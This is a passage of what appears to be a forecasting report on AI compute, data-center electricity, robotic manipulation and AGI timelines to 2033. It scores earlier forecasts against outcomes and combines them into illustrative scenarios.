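Binder also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could control a robot well. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. These are good reasons to think a clever controller can make up for crude hands. But an amputee still feels some of the force through the arm, and the examples don't show that a robot hand can survive millions of grips a year without expensive repairs. The main dispute is whether skill with hands comes almost automatically with general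 intelligence. The slow progress of robots compared with chatbots suggests that it doesn't, though no AI has yet had the general intelligence Binder assumes.

Natural resources look like a smaller obstacle. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would have little effect. Regulation could delay growth for longer. He thinks at least one country would allow the growth for the profit and military power. That is plausible, but a country could easily take years to allow it.

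Even if the argument is right, the robots would probably arrive too late to add much compute by 2033. If the first robots able to do all physical work appeared at the end of 2030, when a million humanoids existed, three yearly doublings would give only eight million by the end of 2033. Car factories could speed this up by switching to making robots, and Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI. But he also estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double. AI could have an effect sooner by directing human workers, because that doesn't need a new fleet of machines.

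### Drug discovery with faster thinking or faster hands

Drug development shows how the two kinds of progress compare. Suppose a successful drug takes 12 years, divided as in the "Today" column. These are round numbers for illustration. "Thinking" means choosing a target, designing molecules and interpreting results.

| Stage | Today | Thinking is instant | Thinking is instant and laboratory work is 10 times faster |
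|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory work | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 0.35 years |
| Trials and approval | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Total | 12 years | 10.5 years | 7.35 years |

Instant thinking alone saves only 12.5% of the time. Making laboratory work ten times faster as well raises the saving to 39%. This seems to support the argument that AI needs robotic manipulation, although a tenfold speedup is optimistic because some steps can't be hurried. The mixtures in the Ginkgo laboratory, for example, were meant to incubate for 20 hours, no matter how quickly a robot moved the plates.

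The table also treats thinking as a separate stage, although its main value may be to shorten the other stages. Suppose the laboratory work takes five rounds of making and testing molecules, and better designs reduce this to two. The laboratory work would then take 1.4 years, and the total would fall to 8.4 years, a saving of 30% without any better robots.

Better thinking could also help more drugs pass trials, which most now fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would still take seven years. Robots would make little difference at this stage, because doctors have to find patients and then wait to see whether the drug works.

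### A rule for forecasters

The earlier test for a binding constraint also works here. The forecaster asks what AI could do by the forecast date if robots had hands as good as a person's and nothing else had changed.

- Manipulation limits capability if AI could then do something it otherwise couldn't do at all. This applies when the robot's own physical work is part of the task, as with Metaculus's model car. It also applies when AI needs results from more experiments than people and fixed machines can run in time.
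- Manipulation limits use if AI could already get the job done with human help or special machines, and better hands would only make it cheaper or more common. Most laboratory work and construction belong here.
- Manipulation limits neither if better hands would change nothing by that date, as with AI research done on computers or a drug already in trials.

Construction would limit capability too if a shortage of electricians delayed the data center for a planned training run.

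## Scoring earlier forecasts of compute, electricity and robots

People have been predicting compute, electricity demand and robots for decades. Many of those predictions were for dates that have now passed, so anyone forecasting to 2033 can check which way they missed and by how much.

### How to score a forecast

A fair score takes four steps:

1. Write down the forecast's exact wording, its date, and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Do this before looking up what happened.
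2. Find the outcome in a source that measures the same thing.
3. Make a rival forecast by extending the trend that people could see at the time. A forecast that did worse than this added nothing.
4. Record the direction of the error as well as its size.

For quantities, a convenient measure is

error = log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome).

An error of +1 means the forecast was ten times too high, and −1 means it was ten times too low. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

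In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups missed badly, but events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance should still happen about once in fifty times.

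Vague forecasts can't be scored. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, warned that progress through ever more compute was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". "Rapidly" doesn't specify a date, so the warning may still prove right. Other forecasts, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast for 2043, can't be scored yet because their dates are still far off.

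A Metaculus user called the community's year-ahead forecast of the largest training run in 2022 "pretty spot-on" and gave the size of that run as 17 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.) The units must be wrong, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had already used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days in 2020. The forecast shouldn't count as a success until someone finds the original question and checks it.

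Memory is also a poor guide to forecasters' accuracy, because people retell spectacular failures and forget forecasts that were roughly right. Most of the forecasts below are famous, so they probably make forecasters look less accurate than they are.

### The compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Their forecast, that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", was so cautious that it could hardly be wrong. The trend line, which many readers treated as the forecast, can be scored.

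*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the line. The line reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days by the release of GPT-3, over five times what GPT-3 used, and passed one million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Extending it to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, gives about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known training run. The line was therefore about 900 times too high, an error of +2.95 orders of magnitude.

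The error came partly from the last systems on the trend line, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two Go-playing programs. Epoch AI treats them as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. When it excludes them, Epoch AI finds that compute growth among the largest models slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018.

A simpler method, which applies a growth rate to GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, did much better. The next table shows the results for four growth rates from Epoch AI's analysis.

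| Growth a year | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 11 × 10²⁶ |
| 6.9 times | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 57 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimated actual | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The growth rates of 4x and 5x a year fit well, but they come from data up to 2024, so they benefit from hindsight. The data available in mid-2020 gave 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. A forecaster using those two rates would have had a range of about 50-fold for mid-2025, with the right answer near the middle.

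### Cotra's inputs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median was around 2050, which she revised to 2040 two years later. Neither date can be scored yet.

Cotra assumed that the cost of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* criticised as too optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, so her assumption was, if anything, too pessimistic. But three years is a short test, and performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

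Cotra also assumed that a developer would spend about $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, in which the most expensive run still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Cotra expected too much spending and too little improvement in chips, and the two errors partly cancel.

The same critic's better objection was that Cotra used single values for these inputs. Her final range of dates therefore left out her uncertainty about prices and budgets.

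### The slowdown that Lohn and Musser expected

Lohn and Musser thought the 3.4-month trend would break within two to three years, and certainly before 2026. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had examined whether such growth could last less than two months after OpenAI's post. Lohn and Musser went further and put dates on it. If compute didn't get cheaper, one training run would cost as much as

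- the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022;
- the search for the Higgs boson, at $13.25 billion, by May 2023;
- a year of the Apollo programme at its share of today's economy, about $450 billion, by October 2024;
- the entire output of the United States by June 2026.

Cheaper chips would hardly help. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date moved by only 11 months.

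They made a similar calculation for chips. They estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI processors a year, and that by the end of 2025 a single training run that followed the trend would need all of them for three years. That supply estimate was far too high. Nvidia, the biggest supplier, shipped 2.64 million data-center chips in 2022, according to a figure cited by Epoch AI. But when demand grows more than tenfold a year, a tenfold error in supply moves the date by only about a year.

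They were right that the trend would break. It probably already had, as they suspected, because GPT-3 was well below the line. Actual costs have grown much more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024).

Lohn and Musser then wrongly concluded that progress would depend much more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and less on scale. Instead, developers kept increasing the compute in frontier language models about fivefold a year. In 2022 Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on one model, and nobody is known to have done so. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all its models and users in the third quarter of 2026.

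A forecaster can easily make the same mistake with this report's central chip forecast. Growth of 2.5 times a year can't last until 2033, but growth of 1.6 times a year would still be very fast.

### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. He expected the world's AI compute to grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

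At that rate the total would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, so the forecast was 10% too low after nine months, well within the error of the estimates. This was an easy test, because manufacturers had already planned most of the chips for 2025 when Dean made his forecast. The central chip forecast gives 138 million for the end of 2027, which would make his figure about 28% too low.

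### Epoch AI's four limits

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow, then combined the estimates. The combined median was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to limit training first, followed by chips.

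| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Power.** Epoch AI began with the power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 MW, so the new run would be 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2, and longer training by 3. Together these give a factor of 24, so

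power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW.

It then estimated the supply. American data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity, which would grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW. Uncertainty about each step widened the estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW.

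The 30 GW forecast was much too low. AI data centers worldwide had roughly 45 GW in September 2026, and about 72% of AI compute is in the United States. If power is divided the same way, American AI sites already have about 32 GW, four years before the forecast's target date.

The assumption about longer training is less certain. Epoch AI later found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. If runs stayed as short as Llama's 72 days, the largest run would need about 17 GW instead of 6 GW.

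Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30–100% a year and chips to get 44% faster each year, which implies that the total computing power sold would multiply by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. The actual figure since 2024 has been 2.5, within that range, but faster chips contributed more to the growth, and higher production less, than Epoch AI expected.

Epoch AI also correctly named the main bottlenecks, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, both of which ran short. It did not expect AI to dominate demand for leading-edge wafers, though it mentioned the possibility. SemiAnalysis now projects that AI will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027.

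Epoch AI's median forecast was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run in 2030. If one run uses 26% of the world's total, as in the power calculation, that implies a total of about 385 million. The central chip forecast is about 1 billion, so if it is right, the total implied by Epoch AI's forecast will be well under half the actual one.

**Data.** A language model's training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is its number of parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. A common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that DeepMind used to test it, says developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D ÷ 20 gives

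compute = 0.3 × D².

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for only 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply, and developers can train on the same data several times. Epoch AI left out AI-generated data because it was unsure how well training on it works.

Data remains the hardest limit to judge. In its 2025 follow-up, Epoch AI still thought data could keep growing to 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that natural text will run out around that time. It also argues that training models to reason, which relies on generated data, may mostly draw out abilities they already have. If that is right, more chips and power would help less than we would expect from the other three limits alone.

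**Latency** limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next, and within each batch the signal has to pass through the layers in order. Extra chips can't shorten these steps much. Epoch AI estimated that each layer adds at least 110 microseconds per batch within a single server, and several times as much when many servers work together. A larger model has more layers and needs more batches, so above some size it can't finish training even in nine months. The lower end of Epoch AI's range for this limit is 6,000 times larger than Grok 4's run, and developers could raise the limit by using bigger batches or faster links.

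Epoch AI assumed that a single training run could take about 26% of the available capacity, which affects its forecasts for both power and chips. *AI in 2030* puts the actual figure at about 2.5%, because labs use so much compute for experiments and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the largest user, had only about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

So the world is building far more capacity than Epoch AI expected, but each training run takes a far smaller share of it, and the two errors nearly cancel. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which is less than the 25 million that a 2.5% share of 1 billion would provide. The run would need 6 GW, or 3.5% of the 170 GW that AI would have in 2030 under the IEA's forecast.

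The median therefore still looks possible. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in September 2026, training compute has to grow by a factor of 4.1 a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Developers now disclose so little that somebody may already have done a larger run. It is also too early to score the claim that power will be the first limit. Chips were the tighter limit in 2026, but power could become the tighter one by the end of 2028.

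### Why early electricity forecasts ran high

In 1999 Mark Mills and Peter Huber claimed in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and the internet could use half of it within a decade. They were wrong by at least a factor of ten. The US government later calculated that data centers used 1.5% in 2006, and even with every office and home computer added, the share was far below half.

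The government's forecast was better but still too high. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency found that data centers' electricity use had doubled in six years to 61 TWh, and projected more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Later estimates put the actual figure at around 70 to 85 TWh. A simple baseline that extended the six-year trend would have given 109 TWh, which is no more accurate.

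Eric Masanet and co-authors explained the pattern in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They counted the world's servers, drives and network equipment instead of extending a trend. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data centers grew 6.5-fold, but electricity use rose only 6%, to about 205 TWh. The energy needed for each unit of computing had fallen by about 20% a year:

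6.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 1.1.

Forecasters who projected the growth in computing and ignored the second factor got numbers several times too high.

Much of this efficiency came from removing waste, which companies could do only once. Many servers had been nearly idle, and new software let one machine do the work of several. Companies also moved from small server rooms to large cloud data centers that need much less cooling. An AI data center now uses about 20% more power than its computers do, so even perfect cooling would save only about 17%.

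The same formula gives a very different result for AI. The computing power of new chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the leading chips become 1.4 times as efficient, so the power that each year's chips need grows by a factor of about 1.8. Masanet and co-authors had warned that efficiency gains might offset only the next doubling of computing.

### Electricity demand since 2023

Forecasts of data center electricity use began to come in too low once the easy efficiency gains had been made. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes these forecasts for the US government, projected that American data centers would use 73 TWh in 2020. It later estimated that they had used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

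Most of the projections that Epoch AI collected in 2024 assumed that data centers' electricity use would grow about 15% a year. Goldman Sachs expected American data centers to use 400 TWh in 2030. EPRI, the electricity research institute, treated 15% annual growth as a scenario of rapid AI expansion, and Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, planned for 10–15%.

The IEA estimates that world data-centre electricity demand grew 17%, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025. That is slightly faster than the growth of about 15% a year needed to reach its 2025 forecast of 945 TWh for 2030. A difference of two percentage points in one year is not a meaningful error.

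Forecasts of AI power capacity have been much less accurate than forecasts of total data-center capacity. Epoch AI's calculation implied that AI power capacity in the United States would grow 47% a year, but the large AI sites that the IEA tracks grew tenfold in two years. This error was hard to see in the total because AI was only about 8% of North American data-center capacity at the end of 2023. As AI's share rises, the same growth in AI capacity will increase the total much more.

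Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made the boldest recent forecast. In early 2025 they extrapolated the growth in chip supply and estimated that the world's AI data centers could need 10 GW of extra power that year, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The 2025 figure was too low, since the chips sold that year need about 15 GW. The 2027 figure also looks low, since about 45 GW was already operating in September 2026.

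The last figure is very close to the 340 GW that the central chip forecast implies for 2030. The two figures don't independently support each other, because both come from multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws, and neither accounts for whether anyone will supply that power.

### Robots and self-driving cars

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed AI researchers about when machines would first manage certain tasks. The median answers were

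- about 5.6 years for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee, which means 2022;
- about 8.4 years for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware, or late 2024;
- about 11.8 years for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest people in a 5 km race through city streets, or 2028.

Robots now fold simple clothes fairly reliably, but they are slower than a shop employee and have trouble with jeans. No robot is known that can build any LEGO set it is given. The forecasts for both tasks were therefore too early. The forecast date for the race hasn't arrived yet, and robots already sprint so fast that they may well meet it. Running has advanced faster than work with the hands, although the researchers expected it to take longest.

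Companies' own promises have been less accurate. In July 2024 Elon Musk said Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoid robots working in its factories in 2025, and later set a target of about 5,000 robots for that year. Tesla fell far short, and in January 2026 Musk told investors that its factories were not yet using its Optimus robots in any material way.

Self-driving cars have the longest record, and Understanding AI collects some of the best-known promises. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

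All three forecasts were wrong. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, operates robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. The forecasts were further off about how widely the cars would be used than about how well they would drive. Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the areas they serve, and much of the delay has come from rare situations, legal opposition, and the work of buying and maintaining a fleet.

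The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins recently wrote that robotic manipulation feels like self-driving did in 2015. If it followed the same path, useful general-purpose robots would be working in about a dozen cities in 2037. One precedent can't support a date that precise. The comparison is also imperfect because a robot that drops a plate does far less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

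Sceptical forecasts have also been wrong. On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would be able to pick people up anywhere within part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has objected that remote staff sometimes help the cars, so the score depends on whether "driverless" allows that. If the word has its ordinary meaning, his date was at least eight years too late.

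His predictions about robot hands and household robots have held up better so far. He said that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no laboratory would have a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026. Neither development has clearly happened yet.

### How much to correct a new forecast

"Too early" in the table means that the forecaster expected the event sooner than it happened.

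| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 compute trend, extended to July 2025 | About 900 times less compute | Far too high |
| Cotra: $1 billion training run in 2025 | Hundreds of millions | Too high |
| Cotra: cost of compute halves every 2.5 years | Every 1.7 years since 2023 | Too slow |
| Lohn and Musser: 3.4-month trend ends before 2026 | It ended | Correct |
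| Lohn and Musser: less reliance on scale | Training compute grew fivefold a year | Wrong, underestimated scaling |
| AI 2027: 2.25-fold growth in world compute | About 10% ahead of the path at the end of 2025 | Slightly low so far |
| Epoch AI: 30 GW for AI in the US in 2030 | About 32 GW in 2026 | Far too low |
| Epoch AI: run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030 | Not due | Still plausible |
| Mills and Huber: half of US electricity | A few percent | Far too high |
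| US government: over 100 TWh in 2011 | About 70–85 TWh | Too high |
| Lawrence Berkeley: 73 TWh in 2020 | Passed by 2018 | Too low |
| RAND: 10 GW of extra AI power in 2025 | About 15 GW | Too low |
| AI Impacts survey: laundry in 2022, LEGO in 2024 | Neither done | Too early |
| Urmson, Ford and Lyft: 2020–2021 | Robotaxis in 11 cities | Too early |
| Tesla: useful robots in 2025 | No material use | Too early |
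| Brooks: no driverless taxis before 2032 | Open to the public in 2024 | Too late |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% for mathematics gold by 2025 | Achieved | Too pessimistic |

The 17 rows amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Urmson, Ford and Lyft were optimistic about the same technology, so they count as roughly one case. The recent forecasts of chips and power are also not independent, because they all missed the same boom.

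Past forecasts for chips and electricity missed in both directions, so the errors are no reason to move a central forecast up or down. Somebody who distrusted high electricity forecasts because of the 1999 and 2007 misses would have made a worse forecast in 2024. The errors do justify a wide range, because the better supply forecasts were off by up to about 50% within five years, and Epoch AI's figure for AI power was off by much more. A range from half to double the central figure is about the narrowest that a forecaster can defend for 2033.

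Of about four separate robot forecasts, three were too early. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%, chance that the next such forecast will be too early.

The size of the correction is even less certain. The self-driving promises have already taken at least twice as long as predicted, the laundry forecast about 1.8 times as long and the LEGO forecast about 1.2 times. None has been fulfilled yet, so these ratios will grow. Tesla's promise is too recent to add much. With so few cases, a forecaster might take a doubling as a rough guide and apply half of it on a logarithmic scale, multiplying the predicted wait by √2, or about 1.4. If a company promised at the end of 2026 that its robots would do most housework within four years, the corrected date would be the middle of 2032 instead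 of the end of 2030. Forecasts by people with nothing to sell should get a smaller correction, and Brooks's taxi prediction needed one in the opposite direction.

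## Combining the parts into one forecast for 2033

Multiplying separate probability estimates for chips, electricity, money and robots can produce a combined probability that is far too low if the parts depend on one another.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a detailed example in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They asked whether, by 2043, AI would be doing nearly all valuable work, at scale and for $25 an hour or less. They listed ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

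| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% |
| AI that learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% |

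The product is 0.4%. The three steps about running costs, robots and mass production multiply to 4.4% by themselves.

The 16% for running costs starts from the human brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Matching that with H100s would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023, so costs had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected chips to provide a factor of 10 to 100. The rest had to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain, and they spread their guesses about that evenly over ten levels, from a 100,000th of a brain to 100,000 brains. The result is sensitive to small choices. Their 16% leaves out every combination in which computing alone costs exactly $25, and including those would raise it to about 25%. (Leaving them out is defensible, because the $25 also has to cover training and the robot.)

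Chips have improved slightly faster than forecast. The cheapest H100 found in May 2023 cost $4.76 an hour, and a B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, cost $5.04 in March 2026. That is a 2.4-fold improvement in under three years, or about 35% a year, compared with the 27% forecast from past chips. Software may have improved much faster. Epoch AI estimated from one test that the price fell 13-fold a year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold fall would take four and a half years. But nobody knows how much compute an AI would need to do every human job.

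The robot step required about 40 million new robots a year, each lasting 20,000 hours and costing up to about $200,000. The price already looks achievable, since humanoids now sell for $13,500 to $100,000, though most can't do much. Production at that scale remains untested. If it grows 50% a year from 2026, as in the central robot case, it reaches about 35 million in 2042, just short of the target. AGI would probably speed that up, so 60% still looks reasonable.

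For chips and power, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven equally likely levels of need and averaged the chances of meeting them. They put the chance of meeting the third level, 1 million wafers and 10 GW, at 86%, and the fourth, 10 million wafers and 100 GW, at 34%. Spread over five years, the wafer totals come to 200,000 and 2 million a year. The four big American designers already used about 380,000 wafers in 2025, and AI data centers had about 45 GW in September 2026. The central chip forecast would require 1.2–6 million wafers in 2033, so the fourth level also looks likely to be met by 2043. Raising the chances to 98% for the third level and 90% for the fourth lifts the average only from 46% to 55%, because the top three levels are still very unlikely to be met.

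### Why the steps depend on one another

Critics call this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and object that the steps share causes. Better algorithms, for example, make AI cheaper to run, reduce the number of chips it needs and help it control a clumsy robot. Success in one area can therefore make up for weakness in another, but this reasoning treats missing any one step as failure.

The list also includes five kinds of event that could delay AI but none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments. If there were three possible events that could speed it up, each with a 5% chance of happening and each enough to put AI back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the total would still be about 3%.

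Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their figures are already conditional. They assume, for instance, that a world on the way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and faces a higher risk of war. For readers who think several steps are strongly correlated, they suggest keeping the probability of the least likely step and setting the others to 100%. Doing this for the three physical steps gives 16% instead of 4.4% and raises the overall estimate to 1.4%. They also apply the framework to 2100 and get 41%, so it doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

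The reply is mathematically correct, since multiplying truly conditional probabilities gives the right answer, but it is very hard to imagine the conditional world properly at every step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six hurdles of 50% each. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles probably has a better than even chance at the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figure for war may have a similar fault. It relies heavily on forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan, but a world that had built enough factories for AGI might depend on Taiwan much less.

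Two steps are enough to show the size of the effect. For any steps A and B,

chance of both = chance of A × chance of B once A has happened.

Suppose each step has a 50% chance overall.

| Chance of B once A has happened | Chance of both |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 25% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 100% | 50% |

A shared cause can easily create this dependence. Suppose an investment boom has a 50% chance of happening, and each step has a 90% chance with the boom and a 10% chance without it. Each step has a 50% chance overall, but two steps both happen 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. Ten such steps all happen 17% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

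### Six scenarios for 2033

A forecaster can handle shared causes more easily by choosing a scenario first and then estimating everything inside it. Three scenarios cover the computing power that owners can run at the end of 2033:

- Growth continues. Sales of computing power at least double every year, and more than 6 billion H100-equivalents are running. This could take 840 GW, about twice the central estimate of AI's electricity supply.
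- Growth slows between 2028 and 2030. The total ends up between 1.5 and 6 billion, a range that includes the central chip forecast.
- Growth breaks. A war over Taiwan, a financial collapse or something similar keeps the total below 1.5 billion.

Each can be paired with fast or slow progress in robotic manipulation. Progress counts as fast if, by the end of 2033, robots can reliably do most everyday manual tasks in places they have never seen.

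The probabilities in the next table are illustrative. The last column gives the chance of "office AGI" by the end of 2033. "Office AGI" means AI that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical occupations.

| Scenario | Probability | What limits capability | What limits use | Office AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, fast | 8% | Ideas, data and slow experiments | Robot production, regulation | 60% |
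| Continues, slow | 12% | Robot hands, for physical tasks | Electricity, slow adoption by firms | 45% |
| Slows, fast | 18% | Compute | Compute for users, robot production | 40% |
| Slows, slow | 42% | Compute, and hands for physical tasks | Compute for users, unreliable robots | 25% |
| Breaks, fast | 3% | Compute | Chips, money to build robots | 20% |
| Breaks, slow | 17% | Compute, and hands for physical tasks | Chips, money, unreliable robots | 10% |

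On these numbers, a shortage of compute holds back capability in 80% of cases, and poor robotic manipulation holds it back in 71%. In the two "slows" rows, a lack of electricity causes the compute shortage if investors keep paying for more chips, and a lack of money causes it if they don't.

Fast manipulation has a 40% chance if compute growth continues, 30% if it slows and 15% if it breaks. The link is fairly weak because robot companies need less compute than language-model developers, but there is some link because both often depend on the same investors. Office AGI is also more likely in the "fast" rows, since rapid progress with robots would suggest that AI research in general was going well.

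Adding up the rows gives a 30% chance of office AGI by the end of 2033 and a 13% chance of both office AGI and capable robots. Multiplying the overall probabilities of office AGI (30%) and capable robots (29%) would have given 9% for both.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Office AGI | Office AGI and capable robots |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 13% |
| Compute continues 40%, slows 50%, breaks 10% | 36% | 16% |
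| Compute continues 5%, slows 50%, breaks 45% | 22% | 9% |
| Fast manipulation twice as likely | 34% | 25% |
| Office AGI 30 points likelier in both "slows" rows | 48% | 18% |

In the last row, AI researchers largely get round the slowdown. This changes the chance of office AGI more than either of the alternative compute forecasts does, although those two forecasts are very different from each other. The forecast for office work therefore depends more on how AI research responds to scarce compute than on the exact number of chips.

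The timing makes this question harder. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extrapolated that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and said automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially. It expected compute growth to start slowing around the same time. The two effects could partly cancel, and a small error in either date could reverse their predicted order.

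### Published forecasts

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and only one requires the AI to use a robot. The other, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires it to pass a Turing test and three narrower tests, none of which involves a physical task. In late 2024 the median forecast was October 2026, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2025 to May 2029. By July 2026 the median was August 2028, so it had moved later by slightly more than the time that had passed.

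The median forecast for the question that includes the model car has moved even more. It was April 2030 in early 2025, according to an old copy of the Metaculus page. It was April 2033 in a Longterm Wiki copy from February 26, 2026, and September 2032 in another copy from the same site made 17 days later. In July it was October 2032, and it has also been November 2030. Differences of a few months between such forecasts therefore mean very little.

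In July, the median date for the question that includes a robot was about four years later than for the one that doesn't. The robot question also has a harder Turing test and a programming test, so the gap doesn't measure how long robots will take.

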